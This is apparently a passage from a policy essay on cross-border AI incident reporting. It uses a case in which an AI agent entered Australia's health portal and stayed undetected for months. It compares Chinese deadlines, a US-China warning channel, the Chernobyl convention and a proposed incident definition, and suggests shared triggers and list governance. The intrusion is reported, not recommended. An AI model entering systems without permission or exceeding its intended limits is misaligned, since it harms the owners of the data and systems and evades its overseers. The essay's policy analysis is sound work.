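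The Chinese rules have the shortest deadlines, but they require the network's operator to report, whether or not AI was involved. If the agent had entered a health portal in China instead, the portal's operator would have had four hours to report the incident, or one hour if the portal was critical infrastructure. This applies if the incident exposed the personal data of more than a million people or met one of the other thresholds. But the deadline helps only if the operator notices the intruder. Australia did not know about its intruder for about three months, and the company that could have alerted it would have had no duty to do so under these rules.

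The same lack of a reporting duty weakens the bilateral channel. Bessent can warn Beijing only about accidents he has heard of, and no general federal law required OpenAI to tell Washington about an incident like this one. Even if OpenAI had told Washington at once and the channel had already existed, American officials would have used it to warn China rather than the victim, Australia, which has no part in the arrangement.

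Diplomats dealt with a similar problem after Chernobyl. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish workers detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify the states its accident may affect, directly or through the IAEA. They did not define the convention's central phrase, "radiological safety significance", so each government still has to judge whether its accident is serious enough to report. But a country in Australia's position would be among the first notified.

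GCSP's suggested definition would probably have covered the Medicare breach, because it includes behaviour outside a system's intended limits. But it may also cover far too many other incidents. If a company's agents did ten million tasks a day and went beyond their intended limits in one of every 100,000, the company would have 100 incidents to report every day. An official reading the reports could easily miss a serious one. The definition also covers autonomous cyberattacks "that cause harm", which still leaves open whether an intrusion with minor effects is harmful.

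### Which terms have to match

The trigger for a warning has to mean the same thing to the sender and the receiver. Governments can agree more easily on a trigger that describes an event than on one that describes a danger. They could, for example, require a report whenever an AI agent enters a computer system without permission and reaches personal data or the controls of essential equipment. An Australian official might consider that a breach of privacy, an American one a security failure, and a Chinese one an *anquan* problem, but all three could agree that it had happened. The Medicare breach would qualify if the agent reached personal records, even if it did no further damage.

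The deadline and its starting point also have to match. If the deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, developers have a reason not to look for incidents. The gaps in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face breach show why a duty to report needs to come with a duty to monitor. Each warning should contain the same basic facts, such as which system acted, what it reached, whether it is still running and whom to call.

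Governments can warn each other about an agreed list of systems while disagreeing about much else. They can call the technology AI or SI, as long as both names cover the listed systems. They can rank dangers differently, impose different penalties and give different reasons for wanting the warnings. China can keep counting export controls as a risk, and the United States can keep treating a Chinese lead as the gravest danger, while both still report accurately and on time. The EU can also keep recruitment software under its own rules, since rejecting a job applicant does not require a warning to other governments.

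Any definition will need changes, and the existing rules give that power to very different people:

| Rule | Who can change its terms |
|---|---|
| EU's computing threshold | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| California's definition of a frontier model | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency starting in 2027 |
| China's Framework 3.0 | The standards committee, which has issued a new edition every year |
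| Company safety frameworks | The company |

The California method is slow but accountable to voters. A company can change its framework quickly, but it also has the most to gain from loosening it. Liu reasonably objects to a few leading companies deciding how everyone governs AI. For the American-Chinese channel, a joint technical group could maintain the list of reportable events and review it every few months, while the two leaders kept control of the agreement.

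That group's voting rule matters as much as its membership. If both countries had to approve every addition to the list, either could keep out an event that embarrassed its own companies. They could instead let either country add an event for a trial period of, say, six months. Removing a permanent event would require both to agree, so an event should drop off the list automatically after its trial unless both countries had found the reports useful. A government might still abuse the rule by adding events that only its rival's companies were likely to cause. The rival could do the same, which would give both a reason to propose events they were willing to report themselves.

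Australia and other countries outside the channel would need a separate guarantee. The two governments could promise to warn any country whose systems an agent had entered. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact, which asks developers to report incidents quickly, could extend the same duty to the rest of the G20, including Australia. Members could take either step without agreeing on the worst danger from AI, but they would have to agree that the owner of a computer system should be told of a break-in within three months.
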